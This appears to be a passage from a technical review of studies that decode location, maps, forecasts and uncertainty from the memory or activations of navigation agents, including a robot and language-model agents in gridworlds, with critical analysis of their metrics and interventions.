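The researchers compared three training objectives: the contrastive method from the hallway study, a method that produced a single predicted image, and a generative model that can produce different images from the same memory. They expected the generative model to gain most from predicting further ahead, because many views are possible several steps ahead.

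They also compared three memory designs:

- An LSTM alone has to fit everything into its own activity.
- An LSTM with slot memory stores a new vector at every step and never overwrites an old one.
- An LSTM with Kanerva memory has only 32 rows of 512 numbers, and merges new information with what is already there.

The main tests took place in Random City, a flat plane with a new arrangement of randomly coloured boxes in each episode. A scripted policy moved the agent between random places, so the network didn't control the agent's route. One decoder predicted the agent's binned position and heading, and another produced a top-down view of the city.

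Predicting further ahead improved both position and map decoding for all three objectives, up to a point. The generative model gave the best maps, and its map error depended most on the prediction distance, as expected. The mean squared error of the decoded map was about 160 for a contrastive network that predicted one step ahead and about 117 for a generative network with Kanerva memory that predicted up to 12 steps ahead. This is a 27% drop in squared error, or about 14% in the typical error per pixel. But the two networks also differ in objective and memory, so the whole drop can't be attributed to predicting further ahead.

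The contrastive networks encoded position best but maps poorly. Gregor and colleagues suggest that an accurate position helps a network distinguish moments within an episode, while a few distinctive buildings are enough to distinguish cities, so neither task requires the full layout.

The slot memory gave worse maps than the Kanerva memory even though it kept every past vector. Gregor and colleagues think the information was probably there but hard for the decoder to extract. A memory that stores a list of signs instead of the odds of being in each of two hallways has the same problem. They conclude that a useful belief state should be compact and easy to read, which is a stricter requirement than containing enough information.

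### Ground that is unseen or forgotten

In Random City, a building appeared on the decoded map when the agent first saw it, and usually stayed there after it left the agent's view. A decoder trained on squared error can only output an average of what might be in places the agent hasn't seen. The map decoder returned one picture, so it couldn't show the alternatives separately. The position decoder could in principle have assigned probability to several places, but Gregor and colleagues reported its accuracy, not the shape or calibration of its output.

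They came closer to measuring uncertainty in a larger landscape of hills, where an agent was trained with rewards to collect blocks. They trained a generative model to draw maps from the agent's memory, and it could draw a different map each time from the same memory. Parts of the landscape that the agent remembered well should look the same in every map, and parts it was uncertain about should vary. If 80 out of 100 maps had a hill in a certain place, the model would be giving a hill there a probability of 80%.

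Of the studies in this section, only this one had a decoder that returned a distribution over whole maps. Like Moreno and colleagues' maze samples, the distribution can show that a hill is in one of two places but not both. However, Gregor and colleagues illustrated it with a few samples and didn't check whether the frequencies were right. It also covered the layout, not which of several similar places the agent was in.

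Forgetting makes the samples harder to interpret. The decoded map gradually faded in places the agent hadn't seen for a while, whereas an ideal filter would stay certain about a fixed hill it had seen clearly. If the samples differ on such a hill, either the memory has lost information or the decoder has failed to recover it. Differences over ground the agent never saw may reflect justified uncertainty. Recording which cells the agent had seen, and when, would make it possible to score the two cases separately.

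### A depth camera and two conflicting scores

Wijmans and colleagues applied the map decoder from their blind-agent study to an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view. They couldn't usefully repeat the memory transplant because the sighted agent already took nearly the shortest route, so a second agent had almost no room to improve.

The memory of an untrained network had a higher map score than the trained agent's memory on IoU (42.9% to 40.1%), but a lower one on balanced accuracy (53.1% to 61.8%). Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of walkable cells and the percentage of blocked cells that the decoder gets right.

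The two scores can disagree when one type of cell is much more common. Suppose that 80 cells out of 100 are walkable and 20 are blocked:

| Decoder | Walkable cells correct | Blocked cells correct | IoU for walkable cells | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything walkable | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Finds most of the walls | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 71% | 77.5% |

The decoder that marks everything as walkable has the higher IoU, even though it has learned nothing about this particular house. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as that of any other constant prediction.

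Something similar could explain the real scores, even with a less extreme imbalance. For example, they would come out almost exactly as published if 42% of the area was walkable, the untrained network's decoder marked nearly everything as walkable, including 90% of the obstacles, and the trained agent's decoder marked 61% of the walkable cells and 37% of the obstacles as walkable. Other combinations would also fit, but this one shows that a lower IoU doesn't necessarily mean training removed information about the walls.

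I would put more weight on balanced accuracy here, but 61.8% is still a modest score.

Both scores also depend on the cutoff at which the decoder's probability counts as "walkable". Log loss would avoid that choice by using the probabilities themselves.

IoU was 40.1% for the sighted agent and 32.5% for the blind agents, but the two tests used different sets of houses, and the untrained baselines were 42.9% and 12.5% respectively. Training therefore raised IoU by 20 points for the blind agents and lowered it by 2.8 points for the sighted one. The comparison doesn't establish whether more sight makes the map more or less decodable.

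### What sight makes unnecessary

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. A blind agent that forgets a wall may walk into it again, while a sighted agent can head for the goal and steer around the obstacles it sees.

In DeepMind Lab, Gregor and colleagues decoded better maps from networks that predicted further ahead, but the agents didn't earn more reward. The agents may have used fixed features on the horizon to find the goal without a map.

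The real robot studied by Janny and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a sighted agent can manage with little memory. The robot had a colour camera, depth sensors that measured the distance to nearby obstacles, and two running estimates of its own position. Its network learned to drive to given coordinates in simulation, then did so in a real building, choosing a speed and turning rate three times a second. The study covers 262 real episodes. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly set the network's memory to zero:

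| When they erased the memory | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3 |
| Only within 2 metres of the goal | 100% | 63.3 |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9 |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9 |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9 |

The robot still reached three-quarters of its goals with memory of at most nine decisions. The blind agents almost never succeeded without memory, and they improved as their memory grew to about 1,000 steps. The comparison is loose, because Janny and colleagues restated the goal relative to the robot's current position after each erasure, and the robot kept receiving position estimates. Each setting also had at most 20 episodes, so a single episode could change the success rate by at least five percentage points. The robot mainly lost its record of where it had already looked, and it sometimes got stuck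 as a result.

In the top row, erasing the memory near the goal unexpectedly raised success from 40% to 100%. Janny and colleagues think the old memory made the robot stop too early because its goal was fixed in coordinates measured from its starting point. A long memory can evidently hurt performance if the network hasn't learned to use it well over the last metre.

Wijmans and colleagues also mention the possibility that sighted agents do remember the building, but in a sparser form, such as a graph of places and the connections between them. Four rooms joined by three doorways need only four nodes and three links, whereas the decoder's grid has 9,216 cells. An agent with such a graph could choose the right doorway and rely on its camera to avoid the furniture. A decoder that had to draw every wall would score badly, even though the memory contained everything the agent needed for planning.

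Either of two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The first would test whether a decoder can predict from the agent's memory which visited rooms connect directly, in houses where the current view doesn't show this. The second would start a blind agent with the sighted agent's memory. A blind agent has plenty of room to improve, unlike a sighted one, and a memory of rooms and doorways should shorten its route even if no decoder could reconstruct the walls from that memory.

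### The space around the agent

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, decoded a much smaller area. They studied agents in simulated rooms, some looking for a named object and others heading for given coordinates. A decoder predicted whether the agent could reach each of 36 places around it, in 12 directions and at three distances. The 36 predictions together formed a coarse local map.

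For the better object-seeking agent, the decoder scored 0.75 at telling whether the nearest place straight ahead was reachable. This score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the decoder ranks a randomly chosen reachable case above a randomly chosen blocked one. Guessing gives 0.5. The decoder scored considerably lower on untrained networks, so training had made this information easier to recover.

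But the decoder did best for places in front of the agent and worst for places behind it. A memory of the room should include the floor that the agent has just crossed, so this pattern suggests that the decoder relied mainly on the current camera view. The evidence from the coordinate-seeking agents is clearer, because a decoder could predict which places were reachable even from their untrained networks. When Dwivedi and colleagues blanked out the images and left only the distance and direction to the goal, places behind the agent became the easiest to predict. A change in the distance to the goal means that the agent has moved, so the place it came from must be reachable.

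Better evidence of memory comes from a decoder that predicted whether the agent had visited its current location before, which can't be determined from a single image. The decoder did better with the trained object-seeking agent than with the untrained networks or a weaker trained agent. In a building with two identical rooms, the same prediction would test perceptual aliasing, because the agent might have returned to the first room or entered the second for the first time. The correct answer would then often be a probability, and the experimenters could compare the decoder's answer with that of an ideal filter.

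Collisions were hard to decode from these agents, but not from the blind ones. The studies used different worlds and decoders, and Dwivedi and colleagues moved their agents along paths that a person chose, which included deliberate collisions. Even so, the contrast is what you would expect if agents with a camera have less need to remember collisions.

Janny and colleagues decoded a full occupancy map of the 3-by-3-metre area centred on their robot. They trained the decoder in simulated homes and tested it in their own building, both in simulation and with memory recorded from the real robot. The maps closely matched the real layout, even around doors and glass walls, which suggests that the memory's information about nearby obstacles carries over from simulation to the real robot.

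The errors were largest in the blind spot of the depth sensors. As the robot moves, ground it has just seen can pass into that blind spot. A lasting map would still include that ground, so the large errors suggest that the memory relies heavily on recent readings. The paper also shows a map of much of the building, but the researchers assembled it from many small maps and the robot's position estimates, so it doesn't show that the memory held the whole building at once.

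### Changing the memory

Dwivedi and colleagues also disabled parts of the network to test whether the agent uses the decoded information, since decoding alone can't show this. They ranked the network's 512 memory units by how much each contributed to a decoder's predictions. Then they fixed each top unit's activity at its average value and let the agent navigate. Because they disabled the units in groups, the results don't show what any single unit does.

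In the object-seeking agent, disabling ten units linked to seeing the target reduced SPL more than disabling 50 random units or 50 units linked to reachable places. Disabling the reachability units made routes less efficient but raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more. Those units contained decodable information about obstacles, but the agent could find its target without them.

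A decoder's labels can be misleading about what an agent uses its units for. In the coordinate-seeking agent, disabling the 50 units most useful for decoding distance from the start brought success close to zero. Six of those units were also among the most useful for decoding distance to the goal, and disabling just these six caused a drastic drop in success. The agent probably failed because it lost track of the goal, rather than how far it had come.

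The decoders also missed a lot of what the agent relied on. When Dwivedi and colleagues disabled half of the units that seemed irrelevant to everything they had decoded, the coordinate-seeking agent's success rate fell from 88% to 58%.

Jin and Jia changed the memory of their maze agent in a more targeted way. The agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new ten-by-ten mazes. They converted each path into a small greyscale image, brightest along the route and fading to either side. They then used canonical correlation analysis to look for weighted sums of the memory's values that rose and fell with weighted sums of the image's pixels. The ten strongest pairs each had a correlation above 0.8.

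Disturbing these directions made the agent's routes much longer. A large enough disturbance anywhere could disrupt a network, so the natural comparison is an equally large disturbance in other directions, similar to Dwivedi and colleagues' comparison with random units.

The analysis matched the agent's memory only to the shape of a path and did not recover a location or a map of the maze. It also left out the period when uncertainty would matter most. To get clean data, Jin and Jia sampled the memory once the agent had settled into a repeated, near-optimal loop. By then the agent had learned the way, and any earlier uncertainty about the layout had probably gone.

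### Forecasts and plans

An agent's memory might also contain information about where it is about to go. Janny and colleagues trained decoders to predict their robot's position and heading up to 20 steps ahead, or about six seconds, and tested them on 39,000 simulated trajectories in new buildings. A linear decoder using only the memory had an average position error of 0.77 metres. At full speed, the robot could travel more than six metres in 20 steps.

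The error fell to 0.44 metres when the decoder also received the goal and the action the robot took just before it reached the predicted position. For a forecast 20 steps ahead, that was the action at step 19, which the memory couldn't have contained, so the lower error is weaker evidence about the memory than it seems. A third version ran the robot's own recurrent network forward without new observations, used an additional trained network to compensate for the missing observations, and had an error of 0.56 metres.

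Accurate forecasts need some information about both how the robot moves and what it will do next. Janny and colleagues reasonably infer a short-term plan, because the decoder often predicted turns correctly. A useful baseline would be a forecast that just continued the current motion, since a robot driving down a corridor is easy to predict without any plan.

All these decoders returned a point, so at a fork they couldn't show whether the memory contained two possible routes.

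To study longer plans, the researchers looked at the network's value estimate, a single number that predicts the reward for the rest of the trip. In one crowded episode, people blocked a doorway on the robot's route. The value fell as the robot tried one way around after another, then jumped when it abandoned that area and turned back. This suggests that the memory tracks whether the current route is promising. The value estimate can't show which alternative routes the memory represents, because many combinations of routes and probabilities have the same expected reward.

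Janny and colleagues compared the robot's choices with a conventional route planner's over 60 real episodes. The two agreed near many doorways, but the robot failed every time on one trip whose walkable route was much longer than the straight-line distance. It also tried routes that a person could have seen were blocked. The researchers found no evidence of correct long-term plans.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studies agents that search for food and water in a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators. The agents see only the nine-by-eleven area around them. A linear decoder could use their memory to predict their displacement 50 to 100 steps into the past and future better than a baseline based on average movement. Like Janny and colleagues' forecasts, each prediction was a single point, with no estimate of uncertainty.

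The agents in this analysis were also trained to output their position relative to the start. Without this objective, decoding fell to chance, so position was in the memory because the agents were trained to report it, as in Kanitscheider and Fiete's touch-only network. Removing the objective also made the agents perform worse in large arenas, so knowing their position was useful, but reward alone hadn't taught them to represent it in a form the decoder could read.

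Knowing the current position may also explain some of the apparent foresight. The agents start in the centre of a bounded arena and often return there. An agent near the eastern edge has probably come from the west and has little room to move further east. A decoder given only the current position could therefore predict both past and future displacement better than chance. The memory would be evidence of a plan only if a decoder could predict future displacement from it more accurately than from the agent's true current position.

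The study finds that the agents preferred to revisit food patches where a measure it calls uncertainty had been high. This measure is the error in the agent's predicted position, which the researchers calculated from the true position. An agent that was confident but wrong could have the same error as one that was uncertain of its position, so the result is a finding about behaviour and doesn't show that the memory represents how uncertain the agent is.

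### Correcting a forecast

Janny and colleagues describe their robot's network as doing something like a Kalman filter, which predicts the robot's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with its sensors. For a position along a corridor, the correction is

new estimate = forecast + [P / (P + R)] × (reading − forecast)

where P is the variance of the forecast and R is the variance of the sensor reading. Suppose a reading differs from the forecast by 0.5 metres, and readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the forecast has the same standard deviation, the filter moves its estimate halfway, by 0.25 metres. If the robot has been without readings for several seconds and the forecast's standard deviation has grown to 0.3 metres, the filter moves its estimate by 0.45 metres. The size of the correction shows how uncertain the filter was.

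The researchers inferred the correction from simulations, rather than by interrupting the robot's sensors and watching what happened when readings returned. In the simulations, they either added noise to the odometry, which is the robot's estimate of its own movement from its wheels, or changed how the robot responded to commands. To compare these changes, they replayed 1,000 five-second sequences of actions and measured how far the altered paths strayed from the normal ones. They call this the "distance to belief", although it is a distance between paths and doesn't involve a probability distribution.

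Noisy odometry lowered the success rate the most, and changes in how quickly or smoothly the robot reached a commanded speed lowered it almost as much. Janny and colleagues conclude that the network relies on both the robot's sensors and a learned model of its motion, and combines them in steps of prediction and correction.

The result supports the claim that the robot relies on odometry. It is weaker evidence for the internal forecast, because a robot that made no forecasts could also fail when its motion changed. A driver who has learned when to turn the wheel will clip the corner in a car with slower steering, whether or not they predict their position. The decoded forecasts make an internal motion model more plausible, but they don't show that the network uses it to correct its position.

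Even a network that combines forecasts and readings might not track its uncertainty. It could move its estimate halfway towards the latest reading every time and still be sensitive to both kinds of change. Cutting off the odometry and other position readings for different lengths of time would distinguish the two cases. After a longer gap, a network that tracks its uncertainty should give the first new reading more weight, and a decoder could measure this by how far the position in the network's memory moves towards that reading.

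That experiment would test uncertainty around a single position. It wouldn't show what the network does when two corridors look the same, because one of its position estimates comes from a separate particle filter that matches the range readings to the building. If the readings fitted both corridors, the particle filter could track both possible positions, but it would pass the network only one estimate, so the network would never have to represent both itself.

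## Language-model agents: a spread-out decoded location when nothing is hidden

A language model can navigate if it receives each view as text and writes back a move. Okcu and colleagues (October 2026) gave such a model the entire grid at every step, with its own cell marked. An ideal filter would put all its probability on that cell, so the correct belief has zero entropy. The decoded belief was still spread out. This makes the study a good control for the earlier ones, where some of the spread could be justified.

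The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It moved through a nine-by-nine grid with 39 walkable cells, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Each prompt contained the current grid and whether the agent held the key, but nothing about earlier steps. The agent therefore had nothing to remember between moves, and its "memory" here is only the model's internal activity while it processes one prompt.

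### What the decoders read

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. Okcu and colleagues took activations from layers 7, 15 and 23 for the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning, and for the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the move. Each token has 2,880 activations per layer, so a set of three tokens gave each decoder 8,640 inputs from a layer.

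A small nonlinear network assigned a probability to each walkable cell, and two linear decoders did the same for the key and the door. Multiplying the three results and discarding impossible combinations gave a distribution over 142 complete task states. The published entropy is calculated over this whole distribution, so it includes uncertainty about the key and door as well as position.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
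|---|---|---|
| Exact location, unseen states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Within one cell, unseen states | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Within two cells, unseen states | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Holding the key, unseen states | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Mean entropy, all 3,194 steps | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Mean entropy, 762 steps in unseen states | 2.788 | 3.020 |

A random guess would find the exact cell 2.6% of the time and come within one cell at most 13% of the time, so the activations carry information about location. If the entropies are in bits, the averages over all steps correspond to probability spread evenly over 2.8 states before reasoning and 4.2 after. If they are in nats, the equivalents are 4.5 and 8.0 states.

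### How the split limits the exact score

To keep the decoders from memorising the answers, Okcu and colleagues trained them on 80% of the task states and tested them on the rest. A task state combines position, key status and door status, so a test cell could still appear in training with a different key or door status. But some cells may occur in only one combination. For example, an agent that has walked through the door normally has the key and has left the door open. If a cell's only state is in the test set, the decoder has no training examples of that cell and learns to give it almost no probability. At best, it predicts a neighbouring cell, which is wrong on the exact score but counts as correct on the within-one-cell score.

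The decoders also had little training data. The prompt depends only on the task state, so every visit to a state produces the same activations at the end of the prompt. Although there were 3,194 decisions, the decoders therefore had at most 114 different training examples before reasoning, or about three per cell. An exact score of 34.8% from so few examples doesn't show that the model was vague about its position. It would help to separately score the cells that appeared in training.

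### Decoder error, missing information or doubt

The grid is unambiguous, so the only parts of the loss left are decoder error and information missing from the tokens that the decoders read. The model itself might also be uncertain of its location, perhaps because it processed the grid incorrectly. This uncertainty would be a failure to use the prompt, which gives the location.

Decoder error accounts for a lot of the spread. The published averages imply a mean entropy before reasoning of about 1.09 on the states used to train the decoders and 2.79 on the test states. The language model was not trained on this split, so the difference must come from the decoders unless the test states happened to be much harder. The lower figure is not necessarily closer to the model's own uncertainty, because a decoder can become confident about a training state by memorising it.

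Before the model reasons, little information about its location can be strictly missing. As long as each task state leaves a different trace in the final prompt tokens, a complete lookup table could recover the location exactly. Decoding location in unseen states also requires a regular code for location that carries over to new cases. A poor score on this test can mean that the model has no such code at those tokens, even though it can find its cell on the grid.

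The results after reasoning are harder to interpret. The wording of the reasoning differs from one visit to the next, which makes location harder to decode. The last tokens may also hold less information about location, because the model is about to name a move. This wouldn't mean the model had lost that information, since a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, including the grid, throughout the reasoning.

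An earlier study of the same model supports this account. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a map of the grid from similar tokens. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, while the accuracy of their best next-move decoder rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. They also edited activations as if the agent or goal had moved. The edits changed the model's choice only when they covered all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Single-layer edits to the tokens that the map decoder had read had no effect on its choice. The model may well read its location from the grid tokens when it needs to.

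Arghal and colleagues nevertheless interpret the blurred positions on their maps as the model's uncertainty. But their decoder, like the one used to produce the blind agents' maps, was trained on reweighted examples, which also causes blur. They repeated examples of rare cell types until each type was as common as the most frequent one. With 100 open cells for every agent cell, the decoder would turn a real 1% chance that a cell contains the agent into about 50%. They also found that more of the model's moves made sense when they allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. But any move is more likely to make sense when the list of candidates is longer, so the proper comparison is with equally long lists of random nearby cells.

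The best evidence about the model's doubt over its location comes from asking it questions. On 15 matched states, Okcu and colleagues asked whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, and the model, which had to locate itself on the grid to answer, was right every time. Decoders reading the original activations were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. In a separate analysis of 45 decisions, the model's answers about walls, key and door became slightly more certain around the point where it settled on a move, with mean entropy falling from 0.392 to 0.336 bits. This is evidence against growing doubt about location, but each question requires a new run of the model, which may compute something it hadn't used in the original decision.

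So the study can show that the decoders add some of the spread, but not how much of the rest comes from missing information and how much from doubt. Decoding the location from the token that marks the agent on the grid would help. If the decoded location were sharp at that token and blurred at the end of the reasoning, doubt would not be needed to explain the blur.

### Moves that fit a wider belief

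Okcu and colleagues also asked whether the model's moves made sense given the decoded belief. They first estimated how much the model values each state, by fitting values that best explained its choices. They then calculated what they call the belief–action gap:

R = maxₐ E[value of a] − E[value of the chosen move]

Both averages are taken over the decoded belief. A gap of zero means that the model chose the best single move given that belief. Over all steps, the mean gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, although the belief widened. On unseen states, it fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the decoded belief without sharpening the estimate of the state.

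But a wider belief can shrink the gap by itself. Suppose going up is worth 1 in cell A and 0 in cell B, going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B, and the agent goes right. If the decoded belief is certain of A, the gap is 1. If the belief is 60% A and 40% B, going up is worth 0.6 on average and going right 0.4, so the same move leaves a gap of only 0.2. A wider belief can also raise the expected benefit of learning the true state before choosing, which rose from 0.214 to 0.314 in the study.

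The fitted values are also a weak basis for the comparison. On held-out states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, where guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%. Some of the larger gap before reasoning may therefore come from how poorly the values describe the model's choices. A useful check would be to blur the beliefs from before reasoning until they are as wide as those from after it, then recalculate the gap to see how much it falls without any reasoning.

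### Edits to text and to activations

The editing experiments targeted the model's choice of move rather than its location. From the last 12 reasoning tokens, a decoder could predict how decided the model was among the four moves with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 from the length of the reasoning alone. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, but replacing all of them at one layer did so in 20.8% of cases.

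Changing the written reasoning worked far better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

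Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the activations. Small edits also failed at first in the flight-recommendation experiment. None of these edits moved the decoded location from one cell to another, so they don't show whether the model acts on that location. The lesions in the sighted agents came closer to testing this.

### Exploring with a local view

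An agent has reason to be uncertain when part of the world is hidden, but most recent tests hide the map and not the agent's position. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on a 19-by-21 grid, which the models uncovered through a five-by-five window. The prompt always marked the agent's cell and kept every cell seen so far, so the models didn't have to work out where they were or remember the map.

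GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b reached the goal in every trial on all three layouts, while several of the other models, all from 2025 or earlier, rarely or never did. On the middle layout, GPT-5 averaged 44 to 48 steps, where the shortest route took 25. Arghal and colleagues saw similar inefficiency in a grid covered by fog, where gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The agent's own cell was visible in that grid too. They did not decode beliefs from the fogged grid, because they left partly visible worlds to later work.

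In *Thinking on Maps* by Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), agents explored small city maps from local views and then answered questions about distances, directions and routes. How they explored made little difference to their accuracy. The form of the record they kept mattered more, and ordered sequences or graphs of places helped most with planning routes. These records are text outside the model, and the questions test knowledge of the layout.

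In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a belief. Their agents explored several rooms with a 90° field of view, and the researchers prompted them to write out a map at each step. The maps often got worse over time, as agents lost track of things they had recorded correctly. After the researchers moved objects, agents tended to keep the old positions even when they had seen the new ones, especially when working from images.

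Zhang and colleagues also used a program to count how many positions each object could still have, given everything the agent had observed. If an object could initially be in any of 100 positions and 10 remain, the agent has gathered half the information needed to locate it, since log 10 is half of log 100. This count is a good measure of exploration, but it doesn't measure what the model believes or cover the agent's own position.

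Other systems record their uncertainty explicitly. According to *Agent-BRACE* (2026), several earlier agents that summarise their situation in text keep only the most likely version, so they track a single hypothesis. Agent-BRACE states in words how confident it is in each claim in its summary. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) keeps a full probability distribution outside the language model, where an operator can inspect it. Neither method shows what the model's activations contain.

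### A room that needs two walls

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a case much closer to perceptual aliasing. In the text game BabyAI, an agent starts somewhere in a six-by-six room, facing in an unknown direction, and sees only what is in its field of view. Patches of empty floor look alike. As in Guo and colleagues' gridworld, seeing a wall ahead doesn't tell the agent where it is along that wall, which here leaves six possible positions. Seeing the opposite wall doesn't help, because the size of the room is known. Only seeing an adjacent wall, say four steps to the left, determines the position.

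An ideal filter would start with 36 equally likely cells, narrow them to six at the first wall and to one at the second. The absence of side walls could narrow the six further.

Kumar and colleagues wrote a program that keeps the map and answers the agent's questions, so they did not decode a belief of this kind from a model. Until the agent has seen two adjacent walls, the program reports only that it can't yet place the room, and it never lists the six candidates. Afterwards it gives probabilities for where an unseen object might be, which describe the object's location rather than the agent's.

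Their results do show that language models can use a weighted belief calculated for them. With access to the program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more BabyAI tasks and needed fewer steps. In a separate household game, the researchers made some hiding places more likely than others. Agents given the probabilities found objects sooner than agents given only the same places in random order, although both groups did about equally well by the end.

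None of these studies measured whether a language model held several hypotheses about its own location. The BabyAI room would suit such a test, because an ideal filter for 36 cells is easy to run. After the agent observes the first wall, a decoder should give six cells a probability of one-sixth each. But the model's prompt can contain every earlier observation, so the decoder might work out the candidates from that record, as it might from a stored list of signs. The agent's behaviour would be a useful second measure. It should look for a side wall when its next move depends on which of the six cells it is in, and not otherwise. The experimenter could also test unequal probabilities by making the reported wall distances unreliable.
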